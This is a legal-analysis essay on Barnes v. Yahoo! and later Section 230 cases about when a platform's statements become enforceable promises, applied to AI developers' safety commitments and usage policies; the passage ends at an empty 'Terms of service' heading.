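# Barnes v. Yahoo! (2009) and whether AI companies' safety promises create liability

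## What Yahoo told Cecilia Barnes and what the court decided

*Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* is a 2009 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. It concerns Section 230, the 1996 US statute that prohibits courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Cecilia Barnes sued Yahoo because it left fake profiles of her online after one of its managers told her the company would deal with them. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had been careless, but not her claim that Yahoo had broken a promise, without holding that Yahoo owed her anything.

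AI companies now make many public statements about how they will test, secure and withhold their models. Barnes is a useful starting point for asking whether a court would enforce any of them, because the judges had to decide what makes a company's statements binding when nobody has given anything in return.

### The letters and the phone call

In late 2004 Barnes ended a long relationship, and her former boyfriend responded by posting profiles of her on Yahoo's site. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain (2009) wrote for the three-judge panel in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* that the profiles contained nude photographs taken without her knowledge, some kind of invitation to sex, and her work contact details. The ex-boyfriend also posed as Barnes in Yahoo's chat rooms and directed men to the profiles. Strangers soon began emailing, calling and visiting her office.

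Barnes followed Yahoo's procedure for reporting unauthorized profiles by mailing a copy of her photo ID and a signed statement that the profiles were not hers. CBS News' *Yahoo Sued Over Naked Pictures* dates that first letter to January 2005. She wrote again a month later and twice more the month after that, but Yahoo did not reply. Meanwhile, a local news program was preparing a report on what had happened to her. The day before it was due to air, Yahoo's Director of Communications, Ms. Osako, called Barnes and asked her to fax the statements she had already mailed. Osako said she would "personally walk the statements over" to the department that handled unauthorized profiles, and that the department would take care of the problem.

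The Digital Media Law Project's *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) dates the call to March 29, 2005. For about two months, Barnes heard nothing from Yahoo and the profiles stayed up. On May 24 she sued for $3 million in an Oregon state court, and the profiles disappeared shortly afterwards.

All of this is Barnes's account. Yahoo moved to dismiss the suit at the outset, and a court decides such a motion as if the facts alleged in the complaint were true. Yahoo told the judges it would "hotly contest" the facts if the case went on. The wording of the promise is also a little uncertain. According to the complaint, as Yahoo! (2009) quoted it in a later court filing, the employee said that Yahoo "would put a stop to the unauthorized profiles." That wording commits Yahoo to a result, whereas in the court's version Osako promised to run an errand and predicted what her colleagues would do next. A trial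 would have had to resolve the difference.

### The duty test, and why the negligence claim failed it

Yahoo moved the case to federal court, where the district judge dismissed it in November 2005. In a passage quoted in Martin Samson's *Cecilia Barnes v. Yahoo Inc*, the judge reasoned that a claim that a service failed to remove third-party content necessarily treats the service as the content's publisher, and that it made no difference that Barnes said she was suing only over an unkept promise. The judge relied on *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 decision in which another federal appeals court had thrown out a similar complaint. Barnes appealed.

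The Ninth Circuit started again from the text. Yahoo had argued that Section 230 gives online services a general immunity from liability for what other people post. O'Scannlain found no such immunity in the statute, which never uses the word. The operative provision, Section 230(c)(1), works through a definition: no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A companion clause rules out any state-law liability inconsistent with that. Reading the two together, the court found that a defendant gets protection when three things are true:

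1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service," a term that easily covers a website like Yahoo's.
2. The plaintiff's state-law claim seeks to treat it as a publisher or speaker.
3. The information in question came from another person.

Nobody disputed the first or the third, so the appeal turned on the second.

Most Section 230 cases are about defamation, but claims of discrimination, fraud or ordinary negligence can also rest on an act of publishing. The court therefore disregarded the claim's label and asked whether the duty that the defendant allegedly broke derives from its "status or conduct as a publisher or speaker." If it does, Section 230(c)(1) bars the claim. Publishing here includes reviewing material, editing it, and deciding whether to put it up or take it down.

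Barnes's main claim was for negligent undertaking, a tort (a civil wrong that requires no contract). Oregon takes its elements from section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. A person who takes on a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognize as necessary to protect someone else must perform it with reasonable care. If they don't, they are liable for the resulting physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk of it or the other person suffered it because they relied on the service. The usual example is a bystander who has no duty to rescue a swimmer but must use reasonable care once they begin a rescue.

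Barnes argued that Section 230 did not bar her claim. Even if Yahoo had no duty to help her at first, she said, it had to act reasonably once it agreed to act, and that duty came from the undertaking, not from publishing. The court rejected this argument. O'Scannlain wrote that a person always undertakes to do something. Yahoo had undertaken to remove profiles, and "removing content is something publishers do." Holding Yahoo liable for doing it badly would therefore treat it as the publisher of the content it failed to remove.

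The Ninth Circuit found support for this in *Hellar v. Bianco*, a 1952 California case. A stranger called a woman after finding her number, with some remarks about her morals, on the bathroom wall of a bar. Her husband told the bartender to remove the writing, and the bartender said he would when he got around to it. It was still there when the husband arrived with a policeman. The California court let a jury decide whether the owner had republished the message by leaving it up. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that if defamation law can treat a failure to remove a message as publication, then Barnes was suing over publication too.

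Barnes also argued that Congress captioned this part of the statute as protection for "good Samaritan" blocking and screening, and it seems perverse for such a provision to protect a company that ignores a victim's letters. The court conceded that this argument had some force, but answered that the statute provides two separate protections. Section 230(c)(1) covers every decision about content that third parties wrote, including the decision to leave it alone. Section 230(c)(2) gives companies that screen content an additional protection for good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material. A company can use this second protection even if it helped create the material and so falls outside the first.

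The judges seem to have had some reservations about the result. In a footnote, they wrote that it might be more straightforward to read "publisher" as covering only affirmative acts of publication, not refusals to remove content, but an earlier decision of their own court prevented them from doing so.

### Why the promise claim survived

Barnes's complaint also mentioned Yahoo's "promise," and at oral argument her lawyer agreed that the claim could be "recast" as promissory estoppel. The judges called the complaint "somewhat unclear," and the theory that won Barnes part of her appeal was to some extent their own reading of it.

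Contract law normally enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Barnes had given Yahoo nothing. Promissory estoppel lets reliance stand in for the missing payment. Oregon's courts look for:

1. a promise;
2. which a reasonable person in the promisor's place could foresee would lead to the kind of conduct that followed;
3. actual reliance on it by the other person;
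4. and a substantial change in that person's position as a result.

Otherwise, the ordinary rules of contract mostly apply. Under the definition the court used, a promise is a display of intention that justifies the listener in understanding that the speaker has made a commitment. The speaker need not have privately meant to commit, as long as they had reason to believe the listener would take their words that way. A court infers from the listener's foreseeable reliance that the speaker meant the promise to be enforceable.

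The court then applied the same test to this claim. It said that the duty in a contract case comes from the enforceable promise, so Barnes was suing Yahoo as "a promisor who has breached" and not as a publisher. This was so even though Yahoo had promised to take down third-party content, which is publishing conduct. O'Scannlain reasoned that to undertake something, within the meaning of the tort, is to do it, so the tort attaches liability to the act of publishing or un-publishing itself. But a person can promise to do something without doing it. The promise is a separate event with its own legal consequences, and it creates the duty whether the person making it is a publisher, a doctor or, in the court's example, "an overzealous uncle."

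The opinion also reaches the same result through waiver. Much of the law consists of baseline rules for dealings between strangers, which people agree to depart from when they make contracts. Section 230(c)(1) is one of those rules, and a company that makes a promise with the apparent intention that a court could enforce it has implicitly agreed to change the rule and cannot then use it as a defense. This argument works only if the promise was enforceable, and it depends heavily on inference. A court infers an intention to be bound from the fact that Osako could foresee that Barnes would rely on her. It then infers from that intention a willingness to give up a federal defense that, as far as the opinion records, nobody mentioned on the phone.

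The best evidence against the court's distinction between negligent undertaking and promissory estoppel appears in footnote 14 of its own opinion. Breach of contract and promissory estoppel both grew out of assumpsit, an old common-law form of action that began as a tort. Negligent undertaking is what remains of that original tort, promissory estoppel keeps some of its character, and plaintiffs today often plead the two together. The court answered that the "promissory character" of estoppel still sets it apart, which comes close to repeating the conclusion.

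On Barnes's account, Yahoo's only steps toward removing the profiles were a phone call and a request for a fax. If undertaking something means doing it, Yahoo had barely undertaken anything, and the tort claim rested on the same few sentences as the promise claim. Both claims also involved the same failure to remove the profiles and the same harm. Yet the court ended its tort analysis once it found that what Yahoo had undertaken to do was publishing, while in its promise analysis it treated the same fact as incidental.

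A better defense of the result than the one about verbs rests on who sets the standard. In a negligence case, the law sets it, and a jury would have to decide how quickly and carefully a reasonable service takes down other people's material. That means second-guessing editorial decisions, which Section 230 exists to prevent. In a promise case, the company has set the standard itself, and the jury only has to compare what the company said with what it did. On this view, the distinction between negligence and promise is sound, but only for promises with definite content. A promise to "act responsibly" would again require a jury to decide what a responsible publisher does.

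### The limits, and what the court left open

The court said a promise can support promissory estoppel only if it is as "clear and well defined" as a contractual offer would have to be. A promise that is vague or hedged with conditions is not enough. A court may not infer a promise merely because a company tried to take something down. Neither "a general monitoring policy" nor "even an attempt to help a particular person" is sufficient. The court said a company can easily avoid liability because "it need only disclaim any intention to be bound."

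These limits are demanding, and Barnes's evidence may not have met them. Osako gave no date. She said she would deliver Barnes's statements herself, but that another department would act on them, and one could describe the call as an attempt to help a particular person. The panel did not have to decide this, and it expressly declined to say whether Barnes had "a viable contract claim." It had considered only whether Section 230(c)(1) barred the claim. It was also describing American contract law in general, and in a footnote it told the district court to follow Oregon law wherever the two differed.

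The court also did not decide whether Barnes had properly pleaded negligent undertaking under Oregon law, because Section 230 barred that claim anyway. Nor did it consider whether Yahoo could use a second defense, Section 230(c)(2), against the promise claim. That defense seems to fit poorly, because it protects action taken to restrict material, and Barnes was complaining that Yahoo had taken none.

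### The amended opinion of June 2009

The court first issued the decision on May 7, 2009, with a passage that it soon withdrew. In Part II of that version of *Barnes v. Yahoo, Inc*, O'Scannlain (2009) wrote that Section 230 is an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to raise and which does not show any flaw in the complaint itself. He concluded that the statute could not by itself justify granting a motion to dismiss, and that Yahoo should have filed a formal answer to the complaint before asking for judgment.

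Yahoo petitioned for rehearing two weeks later. It said in a footnote that it disagreed with the ruling on promissory estoppel but was not seeking rehearing of it. Instead, it asked the court to remove Part II, arguing that neither side had briefed the point and that the court did not need it to decide the case. Yahoo also argued that Part II contradicted earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, which let defendants raise such a defense immediately when the complaint itself contains all the necessary facts. If services had to file answers, and perhaps go through discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence), even in cases they were sure to win, Yahoo argued, they would start deleting material whenever anyone complained, to save the expense. Public Citizen, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups supported the petition.

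The panel amended its opinion on June 22. Its order, printed at the start of the Ninth Circuit's *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2009), deleted Part II and rewrote a footnote. Sager, Johnson and colleagues (2009) explained in *9th Circuit Panel Modifies Yahoo! Decision On Section 230* that some of the original language could have suggested that the statute protects services only against claims under state law. The new footnote said that the protection also covers federal claims, but left open whether the court's analysis would change if it faced one. In *Ninth Circuit Helpfully Amends Barnes v. Yahoo Opinion*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2009) called the deleted passage "poorly researched, sloppy and completely gratuitous," though he noted that its removal did not stop a district court from refusing to apply Section 230 at that early stage. The court left the promise ruling unchanged and denied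 both sides' requests for rehearing.

### Back in the district court

Barnes amended her complaint, and Yahoo again moved to dismiss it. With Section 230(c)(1) no longer available as a defense, the company argued that she had not shown reliance or a substantial change in her position. The district court denied the motion on December 8, 2009.

The news story was decisive on remand. The appeals court had said that Barnes relied on Osako by taking no further action. Proskauer's *Barnes v. Yahoo Opinion on Remand* (2009), a law firm's analysis of the new ruling, adds that after Osako's call Barnes telephoned the reporter and in effect called off the story because the profiles were coming down. The district court thought it reasonable to infer that Osako had called to stop the story. If so, Yahoo had foreseen and wanted Barnes's reliance.

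The judge found the last criterion, a substantial change in position, a closer question. Barnes had not spent money or signed anything because of the call. But one could infer that Yahoo cared about the profiles only while a broadcast was coming, and that once the threat had gone they "no longer presented a pressing issue." She had given up her leverage, and the profiles may have stayed online longer than they would have without the promise. That was enough to survive a motion to dismiss, though she would still have to prove it. Proskauer thought the facts were so peculiar that they were unlikely to recur. Years later, in *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent*, Goldman objected to the Ninth Circuit's extending Barnes to an app's statements to all its users, noting that Yahoo had made its promise to one person in response to her request.

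It also remained unsettled how to measure damages for a broken promise of this kind. The appeals court had noted that American courts disagree. Some award the value of what was promised, as in an ordinary contract case, while others award only what the other person lost by relying on the promise. The first measure would compensate Barnes for not having the profiles removed soon after the call. The second would compare her position with what it would have been if Osako had never called and the broadcast had gone ahead. If the district court was right to infer that the publicity would have pushed Yahoo into removing the profiles anyway, the two measures would give similar amounts. They differ when a promise is valuable but the person who heard it gave up little because of it, since the second measure then yields very little.

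No court seems to have had to choose between them in Barnes's case. The docket showed no trial date at the end of 2009, and Goldman called the case "a great candidate for settlement" in *Barnes v. Yahoo Survives Dismissal Motion on Remand*. The Digital Media Law Project still listed it as pending in August 2014, with no verdict or settlement recorded. If the parties settled, nobody following the case appears to have reported it.

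## When a company's statement to all its users counts as a promise

Osako was talking to one person about one problem when she said that Yahoo would deal with the profiles. But companies make most of their statements about safety to all their users, in terms of service, content rules and sign-up notices. The Ninth Circuit said in Barnes that a general monitoring policy does not amount to a promise, and a federal judge in California had to apply that limit within weeks.

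### Content rules that bind somebody else

Jenna Goddard clicked on a sponsored link in Google's search results, reached a site offering supposedly free ringtones and entered her phone number. Charges for services she hadn't wanted then appeared on her bill. Google's Content Policy required such advertisers to disclose their fees, and this one had not. Goddard was not a party to Google's advertising contracts, so she argued that she was a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties to a contract meant to benefit and who can therefore enforce it.

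Judge Jeremy Fogel (2009) dismissed *Goddard v. Google, Inc.* five weeks after the Ninth Circuit amended its Barnes opinion. He accepted that an intended beneficiary could in theory rely on Barnes, as Jeffrey Doty (2011) explains in *Choose Your Words Wisely*, but Goddard was trying to enforce the advertisers' promise to Google that they would disclose their fees, not a promise by Google. Fogel noted that Goddard did not allege Google "ever promised Plaintiff or anyone else, in any form or manner" to enforce the policy (quoted in Goldman, 2009, *Google Not Liable for False Ads*). Even if Google had promised its advertisers that it would, nothing suggested that the advertisers had wanted that promise for Goddard's benefit.

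Fogel contrasted "general content policies" with the promise in Barnes, which he thought "scarcely could have been clearer or more direct." That overstates the clarity of Osako's call, but Fogel was right that a company can tell users or advertisers what they may not do without saying that it will catch violators. Goldman expected plaintiffs to keep arguing otherwise, and advised websites to trim their lists of prohibited behavior.

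### Meta's terms of service

Unlike Google, Meta had written about its own conduct. Christopher Calise lost about $49 on a car-engine assembly kit advertised on Facebook that never arrived. Anastasia Groschen bought her toddler a toy that looked nothing like the one in the ad. They sued Meta on behalf of users in the same position, citing two passages. In its Terms of Service, Meta said that if it learned of harmful content or conduct, "we will take appropriate action," such as removing content, disabling an account or contacting law enforcement. In its Community Standards, Meta said it removes anything that "purposefully deceives, willfully misrepresents or otherwise defrauds or exploits others for money or property." The plaintiffs alleged that Meta was courting advertisers in China, knowing that nearly 30 percent of their ads broke its rules, and telling employees to ignore violations.

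In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for the Ninth Circuit, turned the *Barnes* duty test into two questions. The first is where the duty comes from. If it comes from something other than publishing, such as an agreement, Section 230 does not apply. The second is what the duty would require of the company. If it would require monitoring third-party content or facing liability, Section 230 bars the claim.

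Two of the plaintiffs' five claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing. That covenant is a duty the law reads into contracts, and it bars one side from depriving the other of what it was supposed to get. Both claims rested on Meta's alleged promises, so Barnes controlled. The claims for negligence and unjust enrichment failed because Meta could have avoided liability only by vetting other people's ads. The claim under California's Unfair Competition Law failed because the court understood it as a challenge to the advertising itself.

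The court did not hold that Meta had made a binding promise. In a footnote, it left the district court to decide whether the terms created an enforceable contract. Nelson also did not ask whether the contract claims would require Meta to monitor content. It is unclear how they would have passed that part of the test, since Meta cannot remove fraudulent ads without reviewing ads. The answer that fits Barnes is that a company can agree to do work that the law could not otherwise require of it, but the two-part test as written has no such exception.

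### YOLO's notices to new users

Eleven weeks later the Ninth Circuit extended Barnes to statements that were harder to call a contract. YOLO was an extension for Snapchat that let users post questions and receive anonymous answers. The company marketed it mainly to teenagers, and it reached 10 million users. YOLO knew that anonymous apps attract bullies, and it showed users warnings. Goldman (2026), in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230*, reproduces the wording from a later ruling:

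- "Be kind, respectful, show compassion with other users, otherwise you will be banned."
- "If you send harassing messages to our users, your identity will be revealed."
- "You'll be banned for any inappropriate usage."

The plaintiffs included three minors and the estate of Carson Bride, a teenager who died by suicide in June 2020 after constant harassment through the app. One minor, A.K., received death threats and asked YOLO to unmask the senders, but got no response. Carson had searched the internet for a way to identify his harassers. After his death, his mother wrote to YOLO repeatedly, and one message bounced because the company's email address for law enforcement did not work. YOLO had no more than 10 employees, and the plaintiffs argued that it could never have policed 10 million users as it said it would.

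The district court dismissed the whole suit, reasoning that the harm came from messages other users had written. In *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc* (2024), Judge Eugene Siler reversed the dismissal of the misrepresentation claims. He found YOLO's statement that it would unmask and ban abusive users "sufficiently analogous" to Yahoo's promise to Barnes. The plaintiffs said they had relied on YOLO's statement when they chose to use the app, and they wanted to hold the company to the statement itself.

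Misrepresentation is a tort about false statements, whereas Barnes's surviving claim was for promissory estoppel. A company can make a promise honestly and break it because its plans fall through, but if it never meant to keep the promise, it misled people from the start. The size of YOLO's staff mattered because it made Siler doubt that the company had ever intended to act.

Siler also narrowed the monitoring question from Calise. He wrote that Section 230 applies at that step only if moderating content is the sole way for the company to meet its duty. YOLO's promise to unmask harassers easily passes this test, because revealing a name doesn't require removing any content. Yahoo's promise to take down a profile would seem to fail it, yet Siler treated Barnes as controlling.

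The product liability claims failed. The plaintiffs said that anonymity made the app unreasonably dangerous for minors and that YOLO should have warned them. The court said the danger came from other users' messages, so these claims faulted YOLO for not moderating. It distinguished *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents of two teenagers who had died in a speeding car could sue in that case because the filter encouraged fast driving regardless of what anyone wrote. The court also refused to treat anonymity as inherently dangerous. YOLO would apparently have won the whole appeal if it had shown no warnings at all.

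### Goldman's objection and the state courts

The YOLO panel wrote that its ruling does not "make all violations of their own terms of service into actionable claims." Goldman doubted this, arguing that plaintiffs who cannot sue over a moderation decision can now sue over what the company said about moderation, and that they will always find some disclosure that seems to fit. He called this "a distinction without a difference." Companies can't easily protect themselves by rewriting their sites, because language that sounds like a promise appears in so many places.

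The court said that Section 230 protects companies from liability for moderating or failing to moderate, but "does not immunize them from breaking their promises." In *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief urging the court to let the claims proceed, called the decision crucial for users.

Goldman also thought the decision contradicted Calise, which had barred a false advertising claim even though such claims concern promises too. This argument is weaker, because Nelson treated the Calise claim as one about the scammers' ads, while the YOLO plaintiffs were suing over YOLO's own words. Goldman's worry about cost has gained force since. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says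 Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company that loses a Section 230 motion must therefore usually finish the case in the trial court before it can appeal, even if its statement turns out not to be a promise.

California's own appeals courts have been less receptive to these claims. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a journalist sued over her ban from Twitter, and the court held that Section 230 barred her contract and promissory estoppel claims. It contrasted a Yahoo employee's personal promise about specific content with Twitter's general rules. In *Lady Freethinker v. Google*, a dispute about animal abuse videos on YouTube, the court treated Google's failure to remove the videos as an ordinary publishing decision. Goldman quotes the court's remark that "numerous courts have recognized the limited scope" of *Barnes*. A Washington state court went further in *Schneider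 v. Amazon.com* (2001), decided before *Barnes*. As Doty recounts, it held that Section 230 protected Amazon's failure to remove certain postings even though the company had promised to remove them within two business days.

State courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of a federal statute. The same sentence in a company's terms of service can therefore support a claim in a federal court in California but not in a nearby state court.

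### "A safe and secure environment"

In February 2025, a different Ninth Circuit panel rejected a claim about a statement to all users. The plaintiff, John Doe, was a 15-year-old in Canada who joined Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, by saying he was over 18. He alleged that the app matched him with four men who raped him on four consecutive days. One of his claims was negligent misrepresentation, based on Grindr's statement that the app was "designed to create a safe and secure environment for its users."

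Judge Sandra Ikuta rejected this claim in *Doe v. Grindr Inc* (2025) because Grindr's statement was "not a specific promise, but a description of its moderation policy," and so Section 230 protected it. She also found the statement "too general to be enforced" compared with the promises in *Barnes* and *YOLO*.

The point about generality is easy to accept because Grindr named no action it would take and no event that would make it act. The point about Section 230 is harder to follow because the statute concerns information that someone else provided, and Grindr wrote this sentence itself. YOLO's notices also described a moderation policy. Perhaps the panel meant that without a specific promise, the claim is only that Grindr failed to keep abusers away from children, which is a complaint about moderation. Goldman compared the two decisions in *First Amendment Doesn't Apply to Descriptions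 of Content Moderation Practices* and said he did not know where they left the law.

*Mazur v. eBay* (2008) shows that "safe" is not always too vague to support a claim. eBay had called its live auctions "very safe" and the auction houses "carefully screened," and a bidder said that fake bids had made her overpay. Doty reports that the district court held that Section 230 protected the statement about screening, because choosing auction houses resembles choosing what to publish. But the court let her fraud claim proceed on the word "safe," which created an expectation about how the auctions worked. A single trial judge made this ruling before *Barnes* was decided, and it is hard to reconcile with *Grindr*.

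### What happened when the cases went back

YOLO had gone out of business, stopped paying its lawyers and defaulted, so no one opposed the plaintiffs in court. Judge Fred Slaughter still refused in March 2026 to give them a default judgment or let them represent a class of users. In May he refused again and dismissed the case. Bloomberg Law's *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying* (2026) reports that he would not let them renew the motions a third time.

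Slaughter held that statements like "No bullying" only described what YOLO allowed and could not be false in the way the plaintiffs' claims required. The notices about banning and unmasking did say what YOLO would do, but only in response to "harassing messages" or "inappropriate usage," and he considered those triggers too subjective to enforce. He also thought the notices addressed people who might misbehave, the "you" in each one, and saw no sign that YOLO meant victims to treat its threats as promises to them. He therefore found it implausible that their reliance was justified.

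His vagueness argument seems weak against a plaintiff like A.K., because any sensible definition of harassment includes death threats. Vagueness is a much better reason to refuse a class action, where a court would have to judge messages to millions of people. The argument about the audience is stronger, and Siler had anticipated it when he wrote that YOLO might call the notices "warnings to others." Still, YOLO showed the notices to every new user, and a teenager deciding whether to join an anonymous app could reasonably find them reassuring.

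Calise has gone better for the plaintiffs so far. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White refused to dismiss the contract claims, finding "unambiguous and well-defined promises from Meta to users," as quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026). White reasoned that if Meta really courted scammers and let them reopen closed accounts, it had plausibly broken its promise to take appropriate action. He added that even if Meta technically kept that promise, it could breach its duty of good faith by acting in bad faith to keep the scams running.

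White also refused to let Meta rely on its disclaimers. He held that a clause limiting its liability was unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, because it would leave users with no worthwhile remedy for any broken promise about known fraud. The Barnes court had said a company can protect itself by disclaiming any intention to be bound, which is different from making a promise and then excluding liability for breaking it. On appeal, Tech Justice Law makes the related argument that Meta disclaimed responsibility for what other people post, not for its own promise to act.

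Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, asked whether Meta had promised to take these measures or merely reserved the right to. He also asked who decides what is appropriate, since a judge who did so would be second-guessing editorial decisions, while leaving it to Meta would give the promise little content. White accepted that there was room for disagreement, and in January 2026 he allowed Meta to seek an early appeal on whether its terms impose an enforceable obligation, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit* (2026). Meta now argues that its terms are "aspirational" and that the Community Standards regulate users, not Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. The consumer groups reply that "will" expresses an obligation. They filed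 their brief in August 2026, and the appeal is pending.

### Specific promises and descriptions of policy

A statement to all users is most likely to count as a promise if the company says what it will do, ties that action to an event a court can recognize, and addresses the people who later sue. Courts tend to treat a statement about what users may not do, or about the kind of service the company runs, as a description of policy rather than as a promise.

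The trial judges disagree about how definite the words must be. In the Meta case, Judge White found "appropriate action" well defined, while in the YOLO case, Judge Slaughter found "inappropriate usage" too subjective. The audience for each statement explains the difference better than the facts do, since both sets of plaintiffs alleged conduct that would break the promise on almost any reading. Meta told users what it would do for them, in a document it asked them to accept as an agreement, while YOLO threatened users who misbehaved.

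YOLO and Grindr conflict over how to treat a statement that does not amount to a promise. If Section 230 protects descriptions of a moderation policy, a company may escape liability for a description it knows is false. If such descriptions are just too vague to enforce as promises, a plaintiff could still sue over one that is precise and untrue. The Calise appeal may settle how specific Meta's terms had to be under California contract law, but it might not resolve the conflict between YOLO and Grindr.

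## AI safety commitments and usage policies tested as promises

AI developers publish commitments to test their models, guard them against theft and hold back any that are too dangerous to release. To enforce one of these commitments the way Barnes tried to enforce Osako's promise, a plaintiff would have to show that the developer made a definite promise and could foresee her reliance on it, and that she did rely on it, changed her position and suffered harm.

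*Barnes* can support an argument that AI companies' safety promises create liability through promissory estoppel, but that argument is hard to find in court filings, and no court appears to have ruled on it. In the closest decision, *Smith v. Substack* (2024), a judge rejected a claim based on assurances from a newsletter company's support chatbot. A stalking victim who sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in April 2026 says the company promised to act on her report and didn't, but her lawyers did not plead promissory estoppel. Whether the argument could work depends mostly on what the companies wrote and who their audience was.

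### The White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The word "voluntary" in the title of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* does not settle whether they are binding, since Osako's promise to Barnes was voluntary too. A bigger problem for a plaintiff is that the companies only "intend" the commitments to last until regulation replaces them, which suggests that they expected binding rules to come later, from regulators.

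Several of the commitments concern effort more than results. The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information about risks, to invest in cybersecurity and to prioritize research on societal harms. They also made more definite commitments to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, including the safety evaluations they had run, and to limit access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to staff whose jobs require it. A court could easily tell whether a company had published a report, but it would have more trouble deciding which models were in scope. The commitments cover only models "overall more powerful" than the company's current best, and the document has no definition of that phrase.

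Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

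A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so these scores do not measure how often companies broke their commitments. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the commitments as written contain no "decidable criteria" for whether a company has done enough, so they wrote their own for scoring companies and refined them when scorers disagreed. One indicator, for example, is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. A judge looking for a definite promise would find the same criteria missing, and would probably dismiss the claim instead of supplying them. This is less of a problem for the indicators on publishing safety evaluations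 or setting up a bounty program for people who find flaws, because the original wording of those commitments already includes something a court can check.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. This commitment is more specific than Meta's "appropriate action" because it specifies both a trigger and a response. But Anthropic would run the tests that determined whether the trigger had been met, and it could rewrite the policy.

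In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), Anthropic explained that its previous policy had "committed" it to bringing risks down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. A plaintiff relying on the older text would want to quote that sentence. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also introduced a roadmap of safety goals and described them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals," which is close to the disclaimer the Barnes court told companies to use.

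Some firm statements remain. Anthropic wrote that it will maintain or improve its existing protections against people with basic technical training using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but that it cannot guarantee these protections will stop attackers who keep adapting. It also wrote that it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The wording of the reporting schedule probably makes it the easiest of these statements to enforce, but it is hard to imagine who could sue over it, because a late report by itself injures nobody.

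Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by July. The February text set one of its thresholds at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company would instead consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. The new test may well be better, but a plaintiff would have to identify which version she relied on and when. Because the policy keeps changing, the company could also argue that it promised very little, since a promise is illusory in contract law if the person making it remains free not to perform. A revision would not necessarily defeat the claim of someone who had already acted on an earlier version.

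### What usage policies promise, and to whom

A usage policy contains rules that users agree to follow, and it often comes with statements about what the developer will do to users who break them.

AI developers may struggle to enforce their usage policies in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that people routinely violate these policies, yet developers had only suspended some accounts and had never sued for damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley think there is a good legal reason for this. Copyright probably does not protect most model weights or outputs, so a developer may have nothing to license. If it sues for breach of contract instead, a court may hold that federal copyright law overrides the claim. The federal statutes on hacking and on circumventing copy protection offer little help.

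Developers nevertheless cite these rules as safeguards. Henderson and Lemley note that when a US agency asked about the risks of openly released models, Meta answered partly by citing its policy prohibiting high-risk uses of Llama 2. They would rather have legislatures distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones, partly because private terms also discourage honest research and restrict competition.

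A victim is in an even weaker position than the developer to enforce the usage rules. She would be trying to enforce a promise that the user made to the developer, as Jenna Goddard tried to do in her suit against Google, and the developer itself might not be able to enforce that promise.

Statements about enforcement provide a stronger basis for claiming a promise, but developers tend to hedge them. Anthropic wrote on its *Transparency Hub*, a page about how it meets its voluntary commitments, that it "may take action" if a user breaks its policy, such as issuing a warning or, in serious cases, a ban. Meta wrote "will" in its terms of service, and the case against it is ongoing. Anthropic is firmer elsewhere on the page, where it wrote that when it detects signs that an account belongs to someone under 18, it disables the account until the user verifies their age. But that statement covers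 only the cases Anthropic detects, and after *Grindr* a court might call it a description of policy rather than a promise.

### Terms of service

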